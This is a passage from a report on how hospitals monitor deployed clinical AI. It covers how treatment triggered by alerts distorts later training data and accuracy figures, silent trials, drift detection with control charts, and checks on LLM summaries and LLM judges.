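The example hospital from the first section admits 1,000 patients a month. Its model flags 114 of them, including 16 of the 20 with the disease. Suppose the model predicts organ failure, which those 20 patients would develop without early treatment. Staff respond to the 16 correct alerts and prevent organ failure in 8 of these patients. The records then contain 12 cases of organ failure, 8 of them with an alert. Measured sensitivity is 67% instead of 80%, and the PPV is 7% instead of 14%. Both figures would be lower still if treatment worked in more of the correctly flagged patients.

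The record is accurate, but it now includes 8 patients who had the warning signs and stayed well. A model retrained on it will estimate the risk from those signs at about half of what it is without treatment. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes what goes wrong when such a model replaces the old one. If the hospital's threshold for an alert is a 10% risk, the old model estimated the flagged patients' risk at 14% on average and alerted the staff. The new model estimates it at 7% and sends no alert, so the 8 patients a month whom the alerts used to save may now develop organ failure.

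Treatment can hide a risk even when no AI is involved, as it did for pneumonia patients with asthma. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to predict death within 24 hours from one measurement at a time. Low haemoglobin, which can be a sign of heavy bleeding, predicted death no better than chance, while age did much better. They argue that doctors can treat bleeding but not age, so treatment prevents most of the deaths that low haemoglobin would otherwise predict. This is plausible, but many people live with mild anaemia for years, which would make haemoglobin a weak predictor even without treatment.

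When a model's AUROC falls, the hospital has to work out whether the model has got worse or is prompting treatment that prevents the outcomes it predicts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) ranks situations by how hard this is. It is easiest when the treatment is introduced with the model and only flagged patients get it. It is harder when some patients were already getting the treatment before the model was introduced, and hardest when other changes in care happen at the same time.

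### Retraining in simulated intensive care

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated these effects with the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. An earlier version, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives more detail.

In the first simulation, the researchers divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death. They then assumed that a certain share of its correct alarms in the next period had saved the patient, changed those labels from "died" to "survived", retrained the model and repeated the process. Because they set the threshold after each retraining so that the model found 90% of deaths, any damage shows up mainly as false alarms.

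After one retraining, specificity was 9% to 39% lower than it would have been without the changed labels. It fell most in the Boston data, from 44% to 27%, although only 5% of the correct alarms had led to a patient being saved. The model would wrongly flag 73 out of 100 survivors instead of 56.

That figure probably overstates the usual damage. Specificity varied a lot from period to period, and the average loss over all the retrainings was 20%. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly rated as safe died because staff neglected them. If a tenth of patients would normally die, this adds about as many changed labels as the 5% of successful alarms. Deaths among patients who looked safe are especially damaging here, because detecting 90% of all deaths then requires a lower threshold.

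A study of a deployed model found a smaller effect. Since October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch to predict when patients on medical wards will deteriorate. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025), Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. In the simulation that best matched the observations, one correct alert in ten prevented a bad outcome. At that rate, retraining lowered the AUROC by less than 2% each time, but the losses added up.

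This study seems to be the closest anyone has come since 2025 to testing the problem in a real hospital. But only the effect on care came from real patients, and the researchers had to simulate the retraining. Someone also had to judge whether each patient would have deteriorated without the alert, which nobody can observe.

A model can also perform worse if it is never retrained. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) trained a model on emergency department data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the following six years. Its average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. The simulation didn't include any effect of the model on care, so it shows the benefit of retraining but not the harm. A gain of this size could easily disappear if each retraining also reduced performance by 1% or 2%.

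### One model's success in another model's data

A model can also damage the data for a different model. In their second simulation, Vaid and colleagues deployed a model for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal, and then used the resulting records to train a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 occurred within three days after a kidney injury. When the kidney model's alarms prevented some of these deaths, the new model learned from patients who had been very ill but survived.

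The table shows specificity in both simulations, with each model set to find 90% of deaths.

| Correct alarms that prevented the outcome | None | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for death, retrained repeatedly (Boston, average) | 60% | 48% | 41% |
| New model for death, after the kidney model (New York) | 63% | 58% | 54% |

The new model's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.86 to no lower than 0.83. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would miss most of the damage, and would have little reason to suspect that software predicting a different outcome had caused it. The effect could also grow as hospitals add models for sepsis, pneumonia and other conditions that can lead to death.

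In the third simulation, the two models ran at the same time. If a doctor responds to the kidney alert by giving fluids, the patient's blood pressure and laboratory results change, and the risk of death calculated an hour earlier is out of date. When clinicians acted on 10% of the correct predictions, about 1% of the predictions became outdated. When they acted on 75%, the share of outdated predictions rose to 25% for the kidney model and 30% for the model that predicts death.

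Vaid and colleagues counted every outdated prediction as wrong, even if a fresh calculation would have given the same answer. Their estimate that each model made the other 1% to 28% less accurate is therefore an upper bound for many situations. A hospital can largely avoid outdated predictions by recalculating all scores after each change in treatment, though that requires new measurements. Changed labels are harder to deal with because they stay in the record.

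### False alarms that become diagnoses

The predictions discussed so far distorted the data even though they were correct. A wrong prediction also distorts the data when a clinician accepts it. If doctors at the example hospital wrongly diagnose the disease in 10 of the 98 patients who had false alarms, the record will show 30 cases instead of 20, and 26 of those 30 patients will have had an alert.

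| False alarms accepted | Recorded cases | Measured sensitivity | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80% | 14% |
| 10 | 30 | 87% | 23% |
| 98 | 118 | 97% | 100% |

The model is the same in every row, but it appears to perform better the more often doctors believe its mistakes. This can happen most easily with diseases that are hard to confirm, such as sepsis.

Adam, Chang and colleagues studied what happens when developers keep retraining a model on labels corrupted by its own errors in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their example, from the earlier paper *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), is a model that wrongly rates an intensive care patient as terminally ill. Doctors switch to palliative care, the patient dies and the record appears to confirm the prediction. At the next update, the model learns to give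 similar patients a higher risk score, which leads to more false alarms and more false labels.

Researchers simulated this problem with about 31,000 intensive care records from Boston, training models on the first three years and updating them every year after that. In most experiments they assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death. With a false alarm rate of 20%, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, because a more flexible model can fit the false labels more closely. Without false labels, the network eventually outperformed logistic regression. A developer who chooses the most accurate model at the start may therefore end up with the one that deteriorates fastest.

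The worst case is far from hospital practice, where clinicians reject many alerts and most patients with a false alarm don't die of it. Adam and colleagues also tested a milder version, in which half the false alarms became labels. A model with a 20% false alarm rate then held up considerably better than one with a 10% rate whose errors all became labels, although both started with about the same number of false labels. Raising the threshold removes only borderline errors, while the simulated clinicians corrected errors of every kind.

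Real clinicians may protect the data less well than the simulation did, because it corrected errors at random, whereas doctors tend to miss the plausible ones. No study seems to have measured how many wrong AI diagnoses become labels in a real hospital's data, or how they affect the next model.

### The patients nobody tests

Even if doctors reject every false alarm, a model can appear more accurate than it is when its predictions influence who gets tested. This distortion, called verification bias, arises when staff test flagged patients more often than other patients.

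Over five months, 100 patients with the disease come to the example hospital. The model flags 80 of them, and their doctors order the right test and make the diagnosis. The other 20 get no alert. Doctors eventually diagnose 5 of these, perhaps because they become much sicker, and the remaining 15 leave with a different diagnosis or none. The hospital knows of only 85 patients with the disease, 80 of whom the model flagged, so it calculates a sensitivity of 94% when the true value is 80%.

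The size of the error depends on how many of the missed patients somebody later diagnoses:

Measured sensitivity = sensitivity ÷ [sensitivity + (1 − sensitivity) × share of missed patients later diagnosed]

Here that share is 5 out of 20, or 25%. At that rate, a model that finds only half of the patients would have a measured sensitivity of 80% (0.5 ÷ 0.625). If doctors diagnosed none of the missed patients, every model's measured sensitivity would be 100%.

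The hospital's other figures do not reveal the 15 missing cases. The PPV is correct at 14% (80 of 570) because doctors tested everyone with an alert. The hospital can detect the missing cases only by testing a random sample of patients without alerts. Until it does, the next model will learn from the missed patients' records to overlook similar patients, and doctors will be less likely to test them.

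Successful treatment lowers measured sensitivity, while missing tests and accepted false alarms raise it. These errors can cancel out, so measured sensitivity can stay at 80% for years even if something has changed.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Checking a model against correct labels can still give a misleading picture of its value. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

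Their example concerns people with terminal cancer who receive radiotherapy to ease their symptoms. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model uses the tumour's growth rate, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would help most.

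Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group but raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% in the second.

| | Slow-growing: alive after six months | Fast-growing: alive after six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: all treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
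| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and the hospital's decision made that prediction more accurate.

The proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and that the mix of patients stays the same. It also assumes that the hospital treated either everyone or no one before introducing the model, and strictly follows a threshold afterwards. To guarantee that the AUROC does not fall when doctors treat the patients with the best outlook, the proof must also assume that the treatment harms neither group. Real care rarely meets all these assumptions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in numerical experiments with ordinary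 treatment effects, some with AUROC gains of more than 0.1, but the experiments still used one feature and an all-or-nothing policy.

The danger is greatest when a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold treatment. Most alerts in this report instead direct treatment to patients at high risk. If the treatment helps, the AUROC tends to fall, as it would at the hospital that prevented organ failure, and managers might switch off a model that saves lives.

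Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility changes how we should interpret results such as the poor performance of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. But it can't explain away that model's performance. The software missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, so its true sensitivity could reach 80% only if the alert had prevented sepsis in nearly all of the 6,128 patients counted as false alarms.

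Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, reveals more in the cancer example. The model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of those patients survived. But a model that helps patients also loses its calibration, because fewer of them die than it predicted. Under the same assumptions, a model that stays perfectly calibrated has either not changed anyone's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model useless for treatment decisions, though it could still help a hospital plan its beds or help patients know what to expect.

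The most reliable way to find out whether a model helps is to compare patients whose clinicians have it with patients whose clinicians don't. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which alerts for acute kidney injury changed what doctors did but did not improve patients' outcomes. In one trial, the death rate at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6% with the alerts and 8.6% without them. Measuring the alerts' accuracy would not have revealed this difference, though it comes from only some of the trial's hospitals and may not hold elsewhere.

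### What clean data would cost

A hospital can keep some of its care unaffected by the model, for example by hiding the alerts from randomly chosen clinicians or wards. This provides outcomes that the model hasn't influenced and also shows whether the alerts help. If they do, the patients treated without them get worse care. Suppose the hospital with the organ failure model hides its alerts for a tenth of its patients. In a year, 24 people in this group would be heading for organ failure, and about 10 of them would miss the early treatment that could have saved them. Even so, 24 cases are too few to measure the model's sensitivity precisely. If it flagged 19 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60% to 91%. Hiding alerts is easier to justify when a model is new and nobody knows whether it helps.

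Hospitals can log what each clinician saw without withholding anything. In Michigan Medicine's *Findings underscore the need to track individuals affected by machine learning predictions*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start recording which patients a prediction has affected. A useful log would include the score, the model version, the time and what the clinician did next. It can't show what the clinician would have done without the prediction, and in Toronto clinicians had already expected about a third of the alerts. Adam and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction, but only for a random sample of patients because asking interrupts their work. A hospital's log may also miss the general chatbots that many clinicians use.

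With such a log, developers can leave influenced labels out of the next round of training. In the Boston simulation by Adam and colleagues, dropping every patient flagged since deployment worked better than any statistical correction they tried. But this also discards the most important patients. At the example hospital, it would remove 16 of the 20 patients with the disease each month and leave the 4 that the model had missed.

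Colacci and colleagues dropped only the flagged patients who had no bad outcome, because an alert might have saved them. This seemed to reduce the damage, but it also removes every ordinary false alarm. At the example hospital, it would remove all 98 false alarms from the new data, so every remaining patient with an alert would have the disease. A model trained mainly on such data would overestimate the risk for anyone with similar signs. Vaid and colleagues tried dropping affected patients or marking them in the data. Neither method fully restored the models' specificity, and neither helped noticeably when a new model followed one that had prevented many deaths.

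## How can a hospital tell that a deployed system is getting diagnoses wrong?

To tell whether a diagnostic system is getting more diagnoses wrong, a hospital has to measure its accuracy before anyone relies on it and keep measuring afterwards. Staff usually notice at once when the software stops running, but they may not notice for months that it is making more errors, because its wrong answers look like its right ones and the true diagnosis often emerges weeks later or never.

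### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software makes predictions about current patients, but clinicians don't see the predictions. They can't change anyone's tests or treatment, so the hospital can later compare the predictions with outcomes the software hasn't influenced.

*The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, in which a blockage makes an infant's kidney swell. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on the new patients, so without the trial, doctors would have received predictions no better than chance. The researchers found that the new infants differed in age, that the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and that the images came in a different format. After they corrected these problems, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two silent trial datasets.

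In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran 12 models silently at Stanford Health Care in California. Each predicted the result of a laboratory test when a clinician clicked to order it. The models' accuracy on live data differed from the estimates based on old records, so Corbin and colleagues recommend using the live figures to decide whether to switch a model on. Such differences may arise because developers sometimes select old records using facts not yet known at the time of prediction. For example, they might leave out patients who later moved to another hospital, but a live model can't identify those patients in advance.

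An LLM needs a trial too, although someone has to read its output to judge it. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes two pilots at Stanford. In one, an LLM wrote summaries before visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, and two-thirds of them were usable. In the other, an LLM drafted shift summaries for nurses, and only one in eight was usable.

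The silent trial also provides the baseline for all later measurements, and a short trial makes that baseline imprecise. At the example hospital from the first section, 20 patients a month have the disease. If the model finds 16 of them in a one-month trial, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If it finds 96 of 120 in a six-month trial, the range narrows to about 72% to 87%.

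The baseline should include the PPV as well as the AUROC. *AI Monitoring*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicted which patients with heart failure would return to hospital. Its AUROC was above the usual standard, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not return. The hospital learned this only because its oversight committee asked how often the alerts were right.

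A silent trial at one hospital is not a reliable guide to how a tool will perform at another. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote a review of such trials, warns in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. There is still no formal guidance on how to run silent trials, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

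### Two monitoring plans at Stanford

Routine monitoring begins once clinicians can see the system's output. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's framework, which has three parts. System integrity covers whether the software runs properly and whether other IT changes have disturbed it. Performance covers whether the output is accurate, and impact covers whether the system still benefits clinicians and patients. Each monitoring plan also specifies who reviews which measures, how often, and what they must do if a measure changes. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, described the same three parts in *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026).

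The table applies the framework to two of Stanford's systems. One is a predictive model that identifies blood tests whose results are unlikely to change, so doctors can skip them. The other is an LLM that screens medical records to find inpatients who may be suitable for hospice care.

| | Laboratory test predictor | Hospice screen (LLM) |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Uptime and errors | Errors, timeouts and response times; whether the same records still arrive intact |
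| Performance | Predictions compared with later test results | Clinicians' agreement; a set of test cases rerun when the LLM changes |
| Impact | Alerts accepted or overridden; clinicians' comments | Share of confirmed patients referred to hospice care |

For predictive models, Corbin and colleagues' software stores each prediction with the time and the data used to make it. A second program later fetches the actual result and pairs it with the prediction. A dashboard then shows sensitivity, AUROC and other measures for all patients and for separate groups.

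Comparing predictions with test results works less well once doctors follow the system's advice, because the tests they skip produce no results. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates in the Presence of Label Selection* (2022) simulates this problem with Stanford's laboratory models and proposes a statistical method for estimating their accuracy across all patients. A hospital could also run a random share of the tests that the system advises skipping.

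For the LLM, Stanford keeps a set of records with answers that clinicians have agreed on. Staff rerun these cases whenever the supplier updates or withdraws a model, because the same prompt may produce different answers in a new model. They also periodically re-extract some of the records, which can reveal that a data source has failed or that clinicians have changed how they document.

Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice screen's suggestions, and 20% of the confirmed patients were referred to inpatient hospice care. Censinet, which sells risk management software, reports in its guide *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare* that Stanford adjusts or retires the screen if too many clinicians answer "Not relevant".

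The 81% resembles a PPV, so it doesn't measure how many suitable patients the LLM missed. It may also be too high, because the clinicians had seen the LLM's suggestion when they judged the patient. Stanford adds these judgments to its test cases. If a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion, the error is recorded as the correct answer for the next test, much as an accepted false alarm becomes a label.

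Impact measures can reveal problems that accuracy measures don't. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a second-hand summary of the framework, reports that a Stanford model for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the leg arteries, failed its impact review because too few flagged patients were getting the right follow-up. Stanford changed the workflow, after which more patients were examined.

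### Three kinds of drift

A model can become less accurate without any change to the software. Researchers distinguish three kinds of drift because each requires a different check.

The data going into the model can change while the disease stays the same, as when the infants' images arrived in a new format. The model then receives data unlike the data it was trained on.

The disease can also become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*). If the number of patients with the disease at the example hospital drops from 20 to 10 a month, the PPV falls from 14% to 7%. The model will seem worse to the nurses, although it recognises the disease as well as before.

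COVID-19 changed the frequency of a disease far more abruptly, from zero to thousands of patients. Censinet describes a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, which tracked a model that predicts death in hospital. Updating the model during the pandemic reportedly raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it alone. That would be nearly the full range between guessing (0.5) and perfect prediction (1.0), so the figure needs checking against the study. The pandemic also changed more than disease frequency, since a new disease changes what the same symptoms mean.

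When the link between the data and the diagnosis changes, a patient with the same measurements gets a different label. This happened with sepsis when the Sepsis-3 definition appeared after Epic had built its first model. The test at Mass General Brigham showed that switching definitions can more than halve the number of patients counted as having sepsis, with no change in their vital signs or blood results.

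### What a check on the inputs can show

Checking the inputs is attractive because a hospital doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. Software compares this month's patients with those from the baseline period and raises an alarm if they differ too much. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which adds up the changes across groups:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

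*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* suggests an alarm when the PSI exceeds 0.25. Suppose that 30% of a hospital's patients used to be over 70 and that 50% are now. Using two age groups, split at 70, the PSI is 0.17, so the alarm would not go off until the share of patients over 70 reached about 55%. A hospital whose model does badly with older patients, as version 2 of Epic's sepsis model did in Boston, should set a lower PSI threshold for age.

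An input check can quickly reveal a broken data feed, a laboratory that has switched units, or a new group of patients. It might have caught the hydronephrosis problem within days. But it can't show whether a change in the inputs affects accuracy. A model may work equally well for the new patients, and then investigating the alarm wastes time. A hospital that tests 100 inputs every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get about five false alarms a week.

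Input checks also miss the third kind of drift, in which a new treatment or definition changes what a set of measurements means. The measurements can look the same as before, so a hospital can detect the drop in accuracy only by comparing the model's diagnoses with patients' actual diagnoses.

### From 4 missed patients a month to 7

Even if a hospital knew every patient's correct diagnosis, it would need time to distinguish a decline in the model's performance from bad luck. If the model's sensitivity at the example hospital falls from 80% to 65%, the expected number of missed patients rises from 4 to 7 a month. But even with unchanged sensitivity, chance alone would produce seven or more misses in about 9% of months, or roughly once a year, so a manager who sees seven misses in one month can't tell whether the model has declined.

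Over six months, 120 patients have the disease, and the expected number of misses rises from 24 to 42. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is the square root of 120 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 4.4. The increase of 18 is about four standard deviations, which chance alone would almost never produce. But by then the model has missed 18 more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity.

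Hospital staff can make this kind of decision in advance by using a control chart. They plot the number of misses every month and investigate if the number reaches a fixed limit. With a limit of three standard deviations above the average, the example hospital would investigate at 10 misses. Lowering the limit to 8 would help it find the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart also takes earlier months into account. Each month, staff take the number of misses, subtract 5.5 (halfway between 4 and 7) and add the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. They investigate when the total reaches 5. Suppose the monthly misses are 6, 8, 7, 5, 9 and 7. The running total is then 0.5, 3, 4.5, 4, 7.5 and 9, so staff investigate in the fifth month, although no single month had 10 misses.

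| Rule for investigating | False alarms if sensitivity stays at 80% | Average wait if it falls to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more misses in a month | One every 2.6 years | 2.5 months |
| 10 or more misses in a month | One every 32 years | 8 months |
| CUSUM total of 5 | One about every 20 years | 4 months |

The CUSUM chart halves the wait compared with the limit of 10 but produces slightly more false alarms. Several research teams have used such charts for clinical AI, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

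Fixed percentage limits can cause many more false alarms. Censinet suggests acting when performance drops by more than 5% from the baseline. At the example hospital, six misses in a month instead of four would lower sensitivity to 70% and exceed that limit. Chance alone produces six or more misses in one month out of five, and staff who investigate that often without finding anything will probably stop.

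A steady average can also hide a decline in one group of patients, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out. Suppose 12 of the 20 patients are over 70. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% for them and rises to 95% for the other 8, the model still finds 16 patients and the average on the chart stays the same. Separate charts for each age group would show the difference, but they would take even longer because the older group has only 12 patients a month.

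### Random audits of patients without an alert

These waiting times assume that the hospital learns about every missed patient, which it may not because of verification bias. If doctors eventually diagnose only a quarter of the missed patients, known misses over six months rise from 6 to about 10 or 11, instead of from 24 to 42. That increase is less than two standard deviations, so the hospital could easily attribute to chance a decline that would have been obvious if it had known about every miss.

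To find the others, someone has to examine patients whom the model didn't flag. The example hospital has 886 of them a month, 4 of whom have the disease. A reviewer who reads 100 of these records at random each month will find a missed patient about every second month. If sensitivity falls to 65%, the expected total over six months rises only from about 3 to 5, which is weak evidence that the model has got worse.

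Reviewers can do better by using the model's scores to choose which records to read. Suppose three of the four patients missed each month are among the 100 who scored just below the threshold. A reviewer who reads all 100 of those records finds all three. The reviewer also reads a random 50 of the other 786 records and counts each missed patient found there as about 16, because each of the 50 represents about 16 of the 786.

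The 50 random records are worth keeping even though they will usually contain no missed patients, because they are the only protection against a model that gives very low scores to people with the disease. Epic's first sepsis model did something like this when staff hadn't yet ordered any tests.

The reviewers shouldn't know the scores, because they may look harder for the disease in patients whose scores are high. They should also wait a few weeks and check what happened to the patients after discharge. The record of the man whose blood clot was mistaken for pneumonia contains no scan, so a reviewer who reads only the notes from his hospital stay may well agree that he had pneumonia.

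### The case for tests that need few labels

Dolin and colleagues argue that most monitoring today is manual, sporadic and too late. They want hospitals to use formal statistical tests with a false alarm rate chosen in advance. The hospital would first test whether the data have changed. If they have, it would test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, then look for the patients most affected and collect diagnoses for them.

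The strength of the evidence depends on how large a drop the hospital will tolerate. Suppose the example hospital accepts a drop of 5 percentage points, from 80% to 75%. At 75%, it would expect 30 misses in six months, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The 42 misses are then about 2.5 standard deviations above the expected number, instead of four above the old average. This is still convincing evidence, but the hospital would have been less sure after three months.

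Dolin and colleagues suggest checking the diagnoses that would be most informative, such as those of patients for whom the model's prediction is most uncertain. A hospital could then check a few dozen records instead of hundreds. They also discuss replacing the true diagnosis with something easier to obtain, such as a billing code or an earlier outcome, but warn that these substitutes can be unreliable, as billing codes were for sepsis.

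One alternative is a model that updates itself continuously, so nobody has to detect drift. Dolin and colleagues object that this requires a constant supply of correct labels, and that the model may adapt to random fluctuations and become less accurate without anyone noticing. Continuous updating also leaves no fixed version to investigate after an error. Another, Bayesian change-point detection, estimates when the data changed, but it depends on good prior assumptions and doesn't identify which patients are affected.

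The argument for setting the false alarm rate in advance is strong, because otherwise each manager makes a new judgement about whether seven misses are too many. But a valid test still gives the wrong answer if the labels are wrong. Dolin and colleagues also don't address why accuracy changes, so their tests would report a decline even if accuracy fell only because staff acted on the alerts and prevented the disease. Their paper covers only predictive models, not LLMs.

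### Drafts and signed notes

An LLM's summary or a scribe's note has no score and no threshold, so hospitals often look for simpler signals. One is how much clinicians change the draft before signing it. Fewer edits seem to mean better drafts, but they can also mean that clinicians have stopped checking. With invented numbers for 1,000 notes:

| | Errors in the drafts | Removed by clinicians | Left in the signed notes |
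|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| June, if the software has improved | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| June, if clinicians check less carefully | 100 | 40 | 60 |

In both June scenarios, clinicians make 40 corrections instead of 70, but the signed notes contain a third as many errors as in January in one scenario and twice as many in the other. Edits for style make correction counts even harder to interpret. In the paediatric emergency trial, clinicians changed most drafts but left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations uncorrected.

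To tell the two apart, the hospital has to keep the original drafts and have someone compare a random sample of drafts and signed notes with the source. For a scribe's note, this requires an observer or a recording of the consultation.

A hospital may leave out such comparisons because they take work. *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco, explains how the university chose its measures for AI scribes. A panel rated each candidate from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility, and kept those that scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility. This is a sensible way to start quickly, but it can exclude a measure that everyone considers vital if that measure is hard to collect.

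Asking users for feedback is cheaper, but few respond. In ChatEHR, Stanford's LLM system, about 5% of people who use the chat window give feedback, and two-thirds of their ratings are positive. Those who respond may not be typical users, and a doctor who hasn't noticed an error will probably rate the answer as good.

### Checking claims against the record

Software can check far more text than people can. The usual method splits a summary into single facts, such as "the patient had a heart scan in May", and looks for support for each one in the record. Shah and colleagues used it on 719 summaries that clinicians had requested from ChatEHR between September and December 2025. The summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each, made up of 0.73 hallucinations, which had no basis in the record, and 1.60 inaccuracies, which contradicted it.

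Half of the summaries contained at most one unsupported claim, up from 44% during the pilot in July. In the pilot, many errors concerned the order of events, laboratory values or who had done what. Some summaries also misrepresented the case as a whole, for example by presenting tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem, which could mislead a doctor about the diagnosis.

Among the users who rated summaries of a patient's history, 73% gave a positive rating, yet half of all summaries contained two or more unsupported claims. Probably many of those claims were trivial, or users didn't notice them. The counts of unsupported claims are estimates, because a checking program can overlook the passage that supports a claim.

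Duke University's hospitals rely partly on readers to catch errors. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, an LLM tool that links every claim in its answers to the data in the record. These links let a reviewer check a claim in seconds, which makes a random audit of LLM answers much faster.

This kind of check misses omissions and confirms any mistake already in the record, such as the 78-year-old man's false history of pulmonary embolism.

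### A second LLM as judge

Another LLM can grade the answers as a whole. Hospitals need to know how often such a judge is right, because average quality scores barely changed in the experiment with planted diagnoses. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge for Evaluating Perioperative Patient Questions* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with physicians at the Mayo Clinic. Patients had asked an AI assistant about their operations. Two physicians classified each of the 1,285 exchanges, and a third helped settle disagreements when needed. The judge received the question, the answer and approved medical guidance.

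| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Physicians: incorrect | 35 | 322 | 357 |

The judge estimated the assistant's overall accuracy at 71.1%, close to the physicians' estimate of 72.2%, partly because the incorrect answers it passed were nearly offset by the correct answers it rejected. It is less reliable for finding individual errors, since it passed 35 of the 357 incorrect answers, about one in ten.

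The judge's usefulness also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In this study, more than a quarter of the assistant's answers were incorrect. Suppose a better assistant gave 10,000 answers, only 200 of them incorrect, and the judge's error rates stayed the same. The judge would correctly flag about 180 answers and wrongly flag about 530. About three in four flags would be false because incorrect answers would be rare, which is also why most sepsis alerts are false.

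The assistant and the judge both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the model learned something false about a drug, it may write the wrong advice and then approve it. The approved guidance reduces this risk, but when none of it was relevant, the judge could rely on what the model had learned in training. The study didn't include a judge from another company, so it is unclear how many of the 35 missed errors came from using the same model for both roles. The questions were also about preparing for and recovering from procedures, and a wrong differential diagnosis may be harder to recognise than wrong advice about fasting.

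A fixed grading scheme can still detect changes between versions. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) used detailed scoring rules to compare seven versions of a documentation tool called Hyperscribe, and median quality rose by about 11 percentage points. A hospital could score each update the same way to catch a decline before giving the new version to everyone.

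### Disagreement among several models

Hospitals can also run several models on the same case and treat disagreement as a warning. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, tested this on nearly 3,000 CT scans with software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Five smaller models with different designs examine the same scan, and the share that agrees with the main software indicates how much to trust its answer. The method doesn't require access to a commercial product's internal workings.

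When the main software reported a bleed, the accuracy gained from warnings about low agreement outweighed the burden of false warnings. When it reported no bleed, the benefit depended on how common bleeds were. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 scans without a reported bleed contain one, and that the five models disagree on 7 of these and on 5% of the rest. The radiologist gets 57 warnings, 50 of them false. Those warnings may be worthwhile for a deadly condition, but Fang and colleagues conclude that the false ones often outweigh the benefit when bleeds are rare.

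The five models tended to fail on scans that radiologists also find hard, such as those with very faint bleeds, so they are least helpful on the scans where radiologists most need help. Shared errors limit every method that relies on several models, including the coloured signals based on three LLMs' ratings.

Tracking agreement over time could still be useful. If the five models normally disagree on 5% of scans and this rises to 12%, something has probably changed, and the hospital can see this without confirming any diagnoses. But training them requires labelled scans for each disease, which a small hospital may not have.

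### Who acts, and when to switch a system off

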